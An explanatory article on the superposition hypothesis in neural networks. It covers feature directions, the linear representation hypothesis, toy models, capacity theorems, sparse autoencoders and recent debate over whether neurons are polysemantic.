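# Superposition and the encoding of relationships in neural networks

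## Activations, features and relations

Superposition is a hypothesis about how neural networks store information. It assumes that each concept a network has learned corresponds to a direction in a high-dimensional space, and proposes that the network can store more concepts than the space has dimensions because the directions need only be nearly perpendicular. The hypothesis matters most in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Several of the field's main tools are based on it, and their output is in effect a list of the concepts present and how strongly each is present.

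Much of what a network has to represent is how things relate to each other, such as who did what to whom, or which colour belongs to which shape. Researchers have asked since the 1960s whether neural networks can represent such relationships, and Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) revisit the question for the current generation of tools in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. Readers need some vocabulary and a little geometry to follow the paper.

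### Vectors inside a transformer

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old ones. Each unit in a layer is a neuron, and the number it outputs for a given input is its activation. An activation vector is the list of all the numbers at one layer for one position in the input. A list of two numbers can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. In a large language model the list has thousands of numbers, and the same geometry applies in a space with that many dimensions.

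Most of the research concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and maintains one running activation vector for each of them, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, in two steps, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) writes in essentially this form:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

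x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention layer moves information between positions. Each of its several heads computes which of the current and earlier tokens to draw on, then adds a transformed part of their vectors to the current one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes how a head that always attends one token back can record the previous token's identity in each token's vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer applies a non-linear function to the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

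Both equations add to the stream without replacing what is already there, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have contributed since. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this channel central to its account of transformers, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens it to a shared memory. The architecture does not guarantee that the concepts in the stream also combine by addition, because what a layer adds can be any complicated function of its input. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

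### Reading a direction

The basic operation for reading such a vector is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. If v has length one, x · v measures how far x extends along v. It is zero when x and v are perpendicular and negative when x points the other way.

A made-up example in two dimensions shows how this works. Let v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) stand for "this is French" and v₂ = (0.8, −0.6) for "this is a question". The two are perpendicular, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. A text that is strongly French and faintly a question might have the activation vector

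x = 2v₁ + 0.5v₂ = (1.6, 1.3)

The dot product of x with v₁ is 0.96 + 1.04 = 2, and with v₂ it is 1.28 − 0.78 = 0.5, so the dot products recover both amounts exactly. Neither entry of x gives either amount by itself, because each entry mixes the two. In theory, individual coordinates of the residual stream should have no special significance, but in trained models some do. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. Even so, most researchers now look for directions and treat single coordinates as a special case.

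"This is French" is a feature: a property of the input that the network represents and uses. The vector that signals it is its feature direction. Usage varies a good deal, and Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, settle for any concept or relation in the input that researchers have tried to measure or manipulate inside a network. Wattenberg and Viégas write the general case as

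x = Σ aᵢvᵢ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

where each vᵢ is a feature direction of length one and aᵢ is the strength of that feature in this particular input. Most of the aᵢ are zero at any moment, since a given text is about few things. One recovers a strength by taking aᵢ ≈ x · vᵢ. The sign is "approximately equal" because the number of features m may exceed the number of dimensions, which is the situation that the word superposition describes, and then the directions cannot all be exactly perpendicular.

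### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks actually store features this way. The phrase predates its present use, but it spread after researchers at the AI company Anthropic adopted it in 2022. Lee and colleagues found two new papers using it that year and 447 in 2025.

Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability work, restated the hypothesis in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) as two tenets. The first is composition as addition: when several features are present together, their vectors sum. The second is intensity as scaling: a stronger instance of a feature has a longer vector in the same direction. Olah was correcting the team's earlier description of features as directions, which had combined these tenets with a separate claim that every feature is one-dimensional. Under the newer definition, a feature may occupy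 a plane or a larger space, with different points representing different values (such as the days of the week), provided that the whole arrangement can be added to other features and shrinks towards zero as the feature weakens. Olah thinks the tenets matter far more than the number of dimensions. Most existing methods could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, but if addition or scaling failed, researchers would have to reconsider basic questions, such as how to think about a network's weights.

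The hypothesis is also ambiguous about how many features it covers. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates a weak form, that "some or many features" have such directions, from a strong form, that "all (or the vast majority of)" them do. Smith regards the weak form as well supported. Researchers have found directions for the sentiment of film reviews and for the latitude and longitude of places, and strengthening one direction in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet made it bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. But finding directions for some features is only weak evidence about what else is in the network, so the strong form needs separate arguments.

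The difference matters for AI safety because one proposal is to enumerate all of a model's features and check each for danger. That works only if the features together account for everything the model does. Smith doubts that they do, partly because of an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program may move its knights correctly because many small mechanisms together produce that behavior, even though no element represents the rule. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that a firmer title, saying the strong hypothesis is wrong, would have been better, and that the hypothesis had by then lost much of its support.

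Lee and colleagues agree that the strong form has counterexamples. They cite a recurrent network (an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time) that stores the position of a token in nested shells, and language models that place the days of the week on a circle. The circle refutes the claim that every feature is a single direction, but it does not by itself conflict with Olah's two tenets, which allow a feature to fill a plane. Almost nothing could refute the weak form, because a defender can answer any failure by saying that this was not one of the "some" features.

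They propose that we stop asking whether the hypothesis is true in general because, they argue, a claim of linear representation has a definite meaning only for a given model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset. With those fixed, the feature is linearly represented if some linear readout, Wx + b, predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance.

The best illustration of relational features is OthelloGPT, a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023. It was trained on move sequences from the board game Othello and never received a picture of the board. The researchers tested whether a linear readout could recover the state of each square from the model's activations. Accuracy was only 62 to 75% when the readout labelled pieces as black or white, but reached 99% at the fourth layer when it labelled them as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of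 the player about to move.

The two descriptions are nearly interchangeable because players take turns, so anyone who knows whose piece it is and whose turn it is can work out the colour. But this requires checking whether two values match, which a weighted sum cannot do. The colours were therefore recoverable from the model, but a researcher who had tried only the obvious colour labels would have reported evidence against linear representation.

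Results also depend on the dataset, the layer and the model. Changing the dataset can overturn a result. One set of word vectors scored 75% on one test of word analogies but below 30% on a larger one. Experiments on sentiment, political perspective and similar features tend to find the clearest linear structure about halfway through the network (at layer 15 in one 28-layer model), but the main theoretical arguments for expecting such structure apply only to the last layer. Nobody has explained this mismatch. A finding about one model may not carry over to its successor, which has different training data and a different space of activations.

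### Probes, steering vectors and patching

Most of the evidence comes from three techniques. The first is the linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train on activation vectors with known labels, as with the Othello squares. If the probe predicts the labels on new inputs, the property is linearly readable from those activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of information present in networks. They caution that researchers must think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information. A probe can succeed on information that the model doesn't use to produce its output.

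The other two techniques change the activations while the model runs. Researchers add a steering vector v to the activations, replacing x with x + cv for some strength c, to see whether behaviour shifts in the expected way. In activation patching, they copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another. If the second run's output changes to match the first's, the copied activations carried whatever made the outputs differ. Researchers can copy a whole vector or only its component within a chosen subspace.

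Lee and colleagues build this distinction into their definition by treating whether a representation forms and whether the model uses it as separate claims. The two are easy to confuse because a probe and a steering vector are both lists of d numbers, and people tend to call either one "the direction" for a feature. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that probes and steering vectors are different mathematical objects. Suppose someone makes every activation at one coordinate ten times larger and adjusts the rest of the network so that the model computes exactly what it did before. A steering vector's entry at that coordinate must then be ten times larger to have the same effect, while a probe's weight there must be ten times smaller to give the same reading. Equating the two therefore requires a further assumption about how to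 measure lengths and angles in the space, which papers often leave unstated.

### Relations, roles and fillers

All the features so far have been properties that an input has or lacks. A relation holds between two or more items, called fillers, which each occupy a role in the relation. Wattenberg and Viégas use the example of a duck perched on a capybara. The duck fills the role of the one on top, and the capybara fills the role of the one underneath. If the capybara perches on the duck instead, the relation and the animals stay the same, but the animals swap roles.

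Both scenes contain a duck, a capybara and an act of perching. If a network represented each scene by adding a duck vector to a capybara vector, the two sums would be identical. A network that tells the scenes apart must therefore encode additional information, either within a single activation vector or across the vectors of several tokens.

Detecting that a network represents a relation is easier than finding how it does so. If a linear probe trained to recognise "the duck is on top" is right 99% of the time, the information is present and linearly readable, and the probe's direction can be added to the list of known directions. But that entry would look the same whether the network had a general way of marking the animal on top, which worked equally well for capybaras, or a separate direction for every pairing of animal and place. These two schemes lead to different predictions about a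 pair of animals the network has never encountered together. This leaves open how trained networks encode which filler occupies which role, and how much of that organisation a list of feature directions can reveal.

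## How many feature directions fit in one space

An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions. If feature directions had to be exactly perpendicular, a language model with 4,096 numbers in each activation vector could store at most 4,096 features, which seems far too few for everything it can write about. Superposition uses nearly perpendicular directions instead. How much a network gains from this depends on how many such directions exist and how much error their overlaps cause when a later layer reads a feature back.

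### Nearly perpendicular vectors

High-dimensional spaces contain a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions, and one can find them by choosing at random. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a standard proof. Build each vector by tossing a coin for every one of its n entries, writing +1/√n for heads and −1/√n for tails. Every vector then has length one, so the cosine of the angle between two of them is simply their dot product:

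u · v = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Each s is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so most of the terms cancel. A sum of n random signs typically has a size of about √n, so the cosine is about √n/n = 1/√n. In 4,096 dimensions this is 1/64, or about 0.016, an angle of about 89 degrees.

Much larger cosines are rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, limits how often the cosine exceeds some tolerance ε in either direction:

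P(|u · v| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−nε²/2)

A set of m vectors contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The probability that at least one pair exceeds the tolerance cannot be larger than the sum of the probabilities for the individual pairs (this is the union bound), and that sum is less than m² exp(−nε²/2). As long as this is no more than 1, there is some chance that a random draw contains no bad pair, and so a set without bad pairs must exist. Solving for m gives

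m ≈ exp(nε²/4)

With n = 4,096 dimensions and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the exponent is 10.24 and m is about 28,000 vectors. Doubling the tolerance to 0.2 quadruples the exponent and gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ vectors. The smallest angle between any two vectors is about 84 degrees in the first case and 78 degrees in the second.

The formula gives a guaranteed minimum, which can be far below the true maximum. For ε = 0.05 it guarantees only 13 vectors, although 4,096 perpendicular ones exist. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the Welch bound, which limits how small the largest cosine can be. In any arrangement of m vectors of length one in n dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine of √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))) or more. For 28,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions this is 0.014, so the largest cosine in the best arrangement is between 0.014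 and 0.1.

### Interference and sparsity

Small overlaps can add up. Suppose that an activation vector is the sum of k active features, each with strength 1. Taking the dot product with the direction vᵢ gives

x · vᵢ = aᵢ + Σ vⱼ · vᵢ

where the sum runs over the other active features. The first term is the strength we want to read and the second is interference. With random directions, each dot product in the sum has a typical size of 1/√n and a random sign. About k of them therefore add up to roughly √(k/n), the figure that Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, take as their starting point. With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions it is 0.16. An active feature then reads as 1 give or take 0.16, an inactive one as 0 give or take 0.16, and a threshold at 0.5 usually tells them apart.

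If half of the 28,000 features were active at once, interference would be about 1.85, nearly twice as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning few are active on any given input.

Even an interference of 0.16 causes some mistakes with this many features. Li and colleagues show that, when directions are random with normally distributed entries, the inactive features' readings for a given activation vector are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. With 100 active features, the threshold of 0.5 lies 3.2 standard deviations from zero, so an inactive feature crosses it with a probability of about 0.0007. Across 27,900 inactive features, that makes about 19 false alarms per input on average. With 50 active features, the average drops below 0.1.

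### The 2022 toy model

The geometry shows that superposition is possible, but a network might not learn it in training. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested this with very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Nobody knows the true features of a large model, so they created synthetic data with known features.

Each input is a list a of m feature strengths. Each strength is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into n numbers, with n smaller than m, and then tries to restore it:

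x = Wa

a′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions w₁ to wₘ, so the first line is the familiar sum of feature vectors, except that training sets the length of each vector as well as its direction. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of x with every feature direction. The network then adds a constant to each result, the bias b, and the ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the loss

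L = Σ Iᵢ (aᵢ − a′ᵢ)²

summed over features and inputs. The importance Iᵢ stands for how much a feature would matter to the task of a real network.

Elhage and colleagues support the sparsity assumption by pointing out that language models know about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens.

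For comparison, they trained the same network without the ReLU. This linear version never used superposition. It kept the n most important features, gave each of them its own dimension and dropped the rest. An approximate formula for its loss explains why:

L ≈ Σ Iᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ (wⱼ · wᵢ)²

The first sum in the loss shrinks as the network represents more features. The second runs over all pairs of different features and grows as their directions overlap. Without a ReLU, interference from an extra feature always increases the second sum by at least as much as representing that feature reduces the first.

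The ReLU changes this balance. If only one feature is active, a feature that points partly the opposite way gets a negative reading. The ReLU sets that reading to zero, so the overlap causes no error. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive readings, but it shrinks the readings of active features too.

Elhage and colleagues first trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions, in which each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were active all the time, a ReLU network behaved like a linear one. As sparsity increased, the ReLU network stored more than five features by placing some in pairs pointing in opposite directions, starting with the less important ones. A larger version with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave similar results.

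#### The phase change

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. The network can store only one feature, or it can store both by giving them the directions +1 and −1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this case for features that are either on or off, each on with probability p. The activation is x = a₁ − a₂. ReLU(x) returns the first feature and ReLU(−x) returns the second, and both are correct unless the two features are on together. In that case x is zero, so both outputs are zero and both features appear to be off.

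When two features share a dimension, both are on with probability p². This produces two errors, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing only one feature and treating the other as absent gives an expected squared error of p. If each feature is on 5% of the time, the error is 0.005 for sharing and 0.05 for storing one, which is ten times larger.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size while varying the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature. Depending on the combination, the network ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored both features in opposite directions. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, and a calculation comparing the losses of the three solutions predicted similar boundaries. The researchers call this abrupt shift between outcomes a phase change, by analogy with water turning to ice.

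The exact boundaries probably mean little outside this set-up. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without a bias exactly and found another regime, in which frequent and important features both receive a weight of about 0.71 and the network does not distinguish between them. Researchers at Redwood Research found that the map looked quite different with other activation functions. But the basic effect of sparsity seems robust, since both groups and two researchers at OpenAI reproduced the main results. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calculates that when features are independent, equally common and rarely active, storing a few more features than there are dimensions helps much more than it harms, so a network without superposition is never optimal.

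#### Polygons and polytopes

In the paper's best-known experiment, a network had two dimensions in which to store five features of different importance. With no sparsity, the network stored the two most important features at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90% it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

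In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, an active feature produces a reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the two features further away. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. A negative bias reduces the positive ones, and longer vectors offset the resulting reduction in the active feature's own reading.

To see what happens in larger spaces, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had:

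Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length one, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others scores 1, and each feature in an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. As sparsity changed, the scores clustered at particular fractions rather than varying smoothly. Each fraction belongs to a shape: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for a pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism (a cube-like solid with one face twisted). Separate shapes lay in perpendicular parts of the space, so features in one shape did not interfere with those in another. Several of the shapes solve the Thomson problem in chemistry, which is to find how electrons that repel each other settle on a sphere.

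The regular shapes depend on all features being alike. When one of five features in a pentagon became rarer, the others moved towards it, and once it was about 2.5 times rarer, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the rarer feature disappeared. Features that always occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions if there was room, and those that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions.

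#### What the toy model says about large models

Elhage and colleagues thought superposition was likely to occur in real networks, but they did not claim that large language models contain pentagons. They described the geometry as almost too elegant to be true, suspected that part of it was specific to their set-up, and wrote that in general it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

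They expected superposition in large models mainly because many neurons in those models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. The toy networks they trained to compute absolute values also developed polysemantic neurons. However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In the earlier example with "this is French" and "this is a question", each coordinate mixed the two features even though their directions were exactly perpendicular. Evidence that trained language models use superposition has to rule out this simpler explanation.

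### Compressed sensing

The central problem of compressed sensing, a field of mathematics that grew rapidly in the mid-2000s, is recovering a long list of mostly zeros from a shorter list of numbers. In general, n measurements cannot determine m unknowns if m is larger than n, but they often can if at most a small number k of the unknowns are nonzero.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by representing red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) has the same position as a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3), and no method could tell them apart from the position alone. But if every colour contains at most two of the three components, salmon is impossible and each position corresponds to a single colour.

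Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others proved in 2006 that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover every list of m numbers with at most k non-zero entries. The usual method chooses, from all the lists that could have produced x, the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. This recovers all the features together, whereas the toy network reads each feature separately with one dot product, a bias and a ReLU. Because the toy network's recovery method is much weaker, limits that hold for compressed sensing also hold for the toy network.

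Elhage and colleagues concluded from this that if each feature is active with a fixed probability p, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The number of active features is then k = pm, which grows with the number of stored features m, so the layer needs at least on the order of pm log(1/p) dimensions. For a layer to store exponentially many features, k has to stay small as m grows, which means that additional features must be rarer and rarer.

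### How many features a layer can read back

Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that papers call capacity, including the number of nearly perpendicular directions. The number of features the next layer can read matters more for a network, and several groups proved theorems about it in 2026.

Garg and colleagues separate two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation means storing features as a sum of vectors. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with x is within ε of aᵢ. They require this for every possible combination of up to k active features with strengths between −1 and 1. For a fixed ε, they prove that the number of dimensions needed

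- is at most of the order of k² log m, and
- is at least of the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), provided that k is small enough relative to m.

Compressed sensing needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions to recover m features when at most k are active. A layer can therefore store many more features at once than the next layer can read linearly. Even with linear reading, though, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions n for a fixed k.

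The upper bound follows from the count of nearly perpendicular vectors. If every pair of directions has a cosine below ε/k, then k active features cannot cause an error larger than ε, even if all their interference has the same sign. Replacing ε with ε/k in the earlier formula gives n ≈ 4k² ln(m)/ε².

The lower bound is harder to prove, because probe vectors can differ from feature directions. Garg and colleagues show that with too few dimensions, some probe must overlap noticeably with at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, and an input that activates these k features raises the error above ε.

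Linear reading requires each probe to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' directions. Garg and colleagues construct an example in which all the feature directions point almost the same way and the probes still work. This is another reason to distinguish probes from steering vectors. Such an example is impossible if all the vectors have lengths close to one, since each probe must then nearly coincide with its feature's direction.

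Adding a bias and a ReLU to the linear reading b · x does not improve the bound for features that are either on or off. ReLU(b · x + c) is positive exactly when b · x exceeds the fixed threshold −c, so if no threshold on b · x separates "on" from "off", the ReLU cannot separate them either.

#### Every combination or most combinations

The factor k² comes from requiring success on every combination of features, including the unluckiest. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks instead how often linear reading works for a given set of active features when the directions are random. Without other noise, all m readings are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

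n ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The requirement now grows with k instead of k². Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar gap for on/off features and the toy model's ReLU readout. If the active features are random and the directions are well spread out, the readout correctly identifies them for k up to the order of n/log m. The readout succeeds on every combination only for k up to the order of √n, even when all pairs of directions overlap equally and as little as possible.

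The difference is large at realistic sizes. With 28,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, and every reading required to be within 0.5 of the truth, Vompa's formula allows 32 active features with a 99% chance of success. If the cosines are all below 0.1, the simple argument that guarantees success on every combination allows only five. Training rewards a network for doing well on the inputs it usually receives, so the larger number is probably the better guide to what a network can use. The smaller number applies when success must be guaranteed for all possible inputs.

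### Linear and non-linear superposition

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by how well a decoder can recover the features, measured by R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains. A feature whose direction overlaps with others is in linear superposition if some linear decoder reaches a chosen R², and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder does.

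By this definition, the two features that share one dimension are in non-linear superposition when they are rare. Shi and colleagues calculate that if each feature is on with probability p, the ReLU decoder has an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.95 when p is 5%. The best linear decoder has an R² of 0.5 however rare the features are. Their bounds imply that for m independent features with equal variance in n dimensions, the average R² of a linear decoder cannot exceed n/m, which is about 0.15 for 28,000 features in 4,096 dimensions.

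This is compatible with Vompa's result that linear readings can identify 32 active features with 99% reliability, because R² and a threshold measure different things. If 32 of 28,000 features are active, each one is on in about one input in 900, so its variance is tiny. Interference of about 0.09 on every input is large by comparison and makes R² poor, but it rarely pushes a reading across a threshold of 0.5. A linear probe that classifies features as present or absent can therefore succeed even when the features are in non-linear superposition. The claim that features are "linearly readable" is ambiguous unless it specifies which measure is used.

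Prieto and colleagues mainly study features that are not independent. They trained the toy network on lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia text. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, and the network gave them overlapping directions, so the presence of one raised the reading for the other. Since the other word was often present too, this interference made the reading more accurate.

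The effect was clearest in networks with few dimensions and in those trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Suppressing interference with a ReLU requires a vector of length about one for every feature, so the squared weights add up to roughly m, the number of features. Using correlations to reconstruct the features linearly requires a total of only about n, the number of dimensions, so weight decay favors this solution.

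Features can be treated as nearly perpendicular directions whose interference is random noise when they are sparse and uncorrelated, but real features are often correlated. Relying on correlations also has a drawback, because a network sometimes has to recognise a combination without the words that usually accompany it, as in Vompa's example of "Christmas in July".

The capacity theorems also take the list of features as given. Each feature has a strength or is either on or off, and any small set may be active together. In such a list, "the duck is on top" is one more entry, unrelated to "duck". A network may have enough room to store every relation as a separate feature. In Vompa's formula, going from 28,000 features to a million requires only about a quarter more dimensions if the number active at once stays the same.

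## Whether trained networks use superposition

Elhage and colleagues could count how many features their toy networks had stored. For language models, most of the evidence is indirect. It also concerns three claims that people often discuss under the one name of superposition:

- Single neurons respond to unrelated inputs. This is polysemanticity.
- The residual stream holds more features than it has dimensions.
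- The neurons of an MLP layer compute more functions than there are neurons. Researchers call this computation in superposition.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one possible explanation for it. Polysemanticity also arises when feature directions do not line up with single neurons, so it does not establish either of the other claims. The residual stream could represent more features than it has dimensions even if every neuron represented a single feature.

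It helps to write the output of an MLP layer as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σ hⱼ(x) wⱼ

Here hⱼ(x) is the activation of neuron j, and wⱼ is a fixed output vector that the neuron multiplies by its activation and adds to the residual stream. A neuron fires when its activation is far from zero. In many current models the activation can be negative, in which case the neuron adds a positive multiple of −wⱼ. Researchers can study both which inputs make a neuron fire and how its output vector affects later layers. Most of the early evidence for polysemanticity concerned only the inputs.

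### Sparse autoencoders

If single neurons are hard to interpret, an alternative is to search for the feature directions themselves. The sparse autoencoder is the most widely used method for this. It is a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of another model. Its first layer, the encoder, computes a strength for each of F features:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation vector from these strengths:

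x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

The vectors dᵢ are the learned dictionary of feature directions, c is a constant vector, and F is usually much larger than the number of dimensions. Training minimises

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero on any given input, and λ sets the balance between the two. Like the standard method in compressed sensing, the autoencoder looks for a representation with a small sum of absolute values, but it has to learn the directions as well as the strengths. Without the factor |dᵢ|, it could escape the penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction very long.

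*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The team trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves nearly 12 million live features in the largest dictionary. Anthropic has not published the width of Sonnet's residual stream, but this width is typically thousands or tens of thousands of dimensions in language models.

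Many of the features were easy to interpret. Besides the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, there was one for brain science. Some responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the researchers had trained the dictionaries only on text. Increasing a feature's strength often changed the model's output in the expected way. Earlier successes had come from much smaller models, so these results settled the important practical question of whether the method could work on larger ones.

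### Why a good dictionary is weak evidence

Templeton and colleagues reported twelve million interpretable directions in the residual stream, but this count does not prove that the stream is in superposition. They took the superposition hypothesis as their starting point. They also chose the dictionary sizes, so the number of entries in a dictionary does not measure the number of features in the model.

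A dictionary can have more directions than dimensions even when the network has no superposition. Suppose a network stores "this is French" and "this is a question" in two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. A dictionary with one unit-length entry for each feature has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 on a French question, leaving out the factor λ. A third unit-length entry halfway between the two can rebuild the same vector alone with a strength of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. When French questions are common, training therefore favours three directions in a two-dimensional space.

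Entries that look interpretable are not conclusive evidence either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such networks have learned nothing, so some of the apparent meaning must come from the input text or the method. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

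Dictionaries also leave out a lot. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing a model's residual stream at one layer with the reconstruction from one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time. By this estimate, the model's predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The missing part could be more features of the same kind, or something that a sparse sum of directions cannot express.

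Still, the dictionaries' success is some evidence about the structure of activations. A commenter in the forum thread *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition* had expected principal component analysis, an older method that finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, to do better on the most important features. Sparse dictionaries gave more interpretable results, which suggests that activations are sums of a few items from a long list. This supports the assumption of sparsity but doesn't show how long the list is. The Sonnet dictionaries describe the residual stream, so they give no direct evidence about how MLP neurons compute.

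### Are the neurons polysemantic after all?

The best-known polysemantic neurons come from InceptionV1, an image classifier researchers studied closely around 2020. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In one circuit, the network appeared to spread the signal from a car detector in one layer across a set of dog neurons in the next. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues thought the network was storing the car in a combination of unrelated neurons so that later layers could recover it, and they called this superposition.

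In October 2026 Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew this interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata reports that no later layer reads the supposed combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after Cammarata retrained the network with an improved architecture and the same size and training data. Cammarata attributes the earlier difficulty to poor learning in the deep layers and weak tools for studying them.

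Cammarata also trained versions of the new network that varied 300-fold in size. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will put more unrelated features into each neuron. Instead, neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as all cars, while neurons in the larger networks separated particular kinds of car. This result may conflict less with the 2022 toy model than it appears to, because the features in most of the toy experiments were independent, so there was no broader concept for the network to learn in their place.

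Many of the remaining cases fit a pattern that Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually comes to detect inputs related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call its inputs unrelated.

Cammarata and colleagues estimate that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with one job when positive and another when negative counts as two poles with one job each. Cammarata says the figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single thing. A generous reader could find one job where a strict reader finds three. There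 is also contrary evidence from image models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components in AlexNet, another early image classifier, and finds that neurons explain the network less completely and are harder to interpret.

Testing what neurons do depends less on this kind of judgement. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They estimated how much each neuron affected the choice between "is" and "are", kept the most influential neurons, and set all other MLP neurons to their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved the model's preference almost completely. Setting only those neurons to their averages almost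 eliminated it. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

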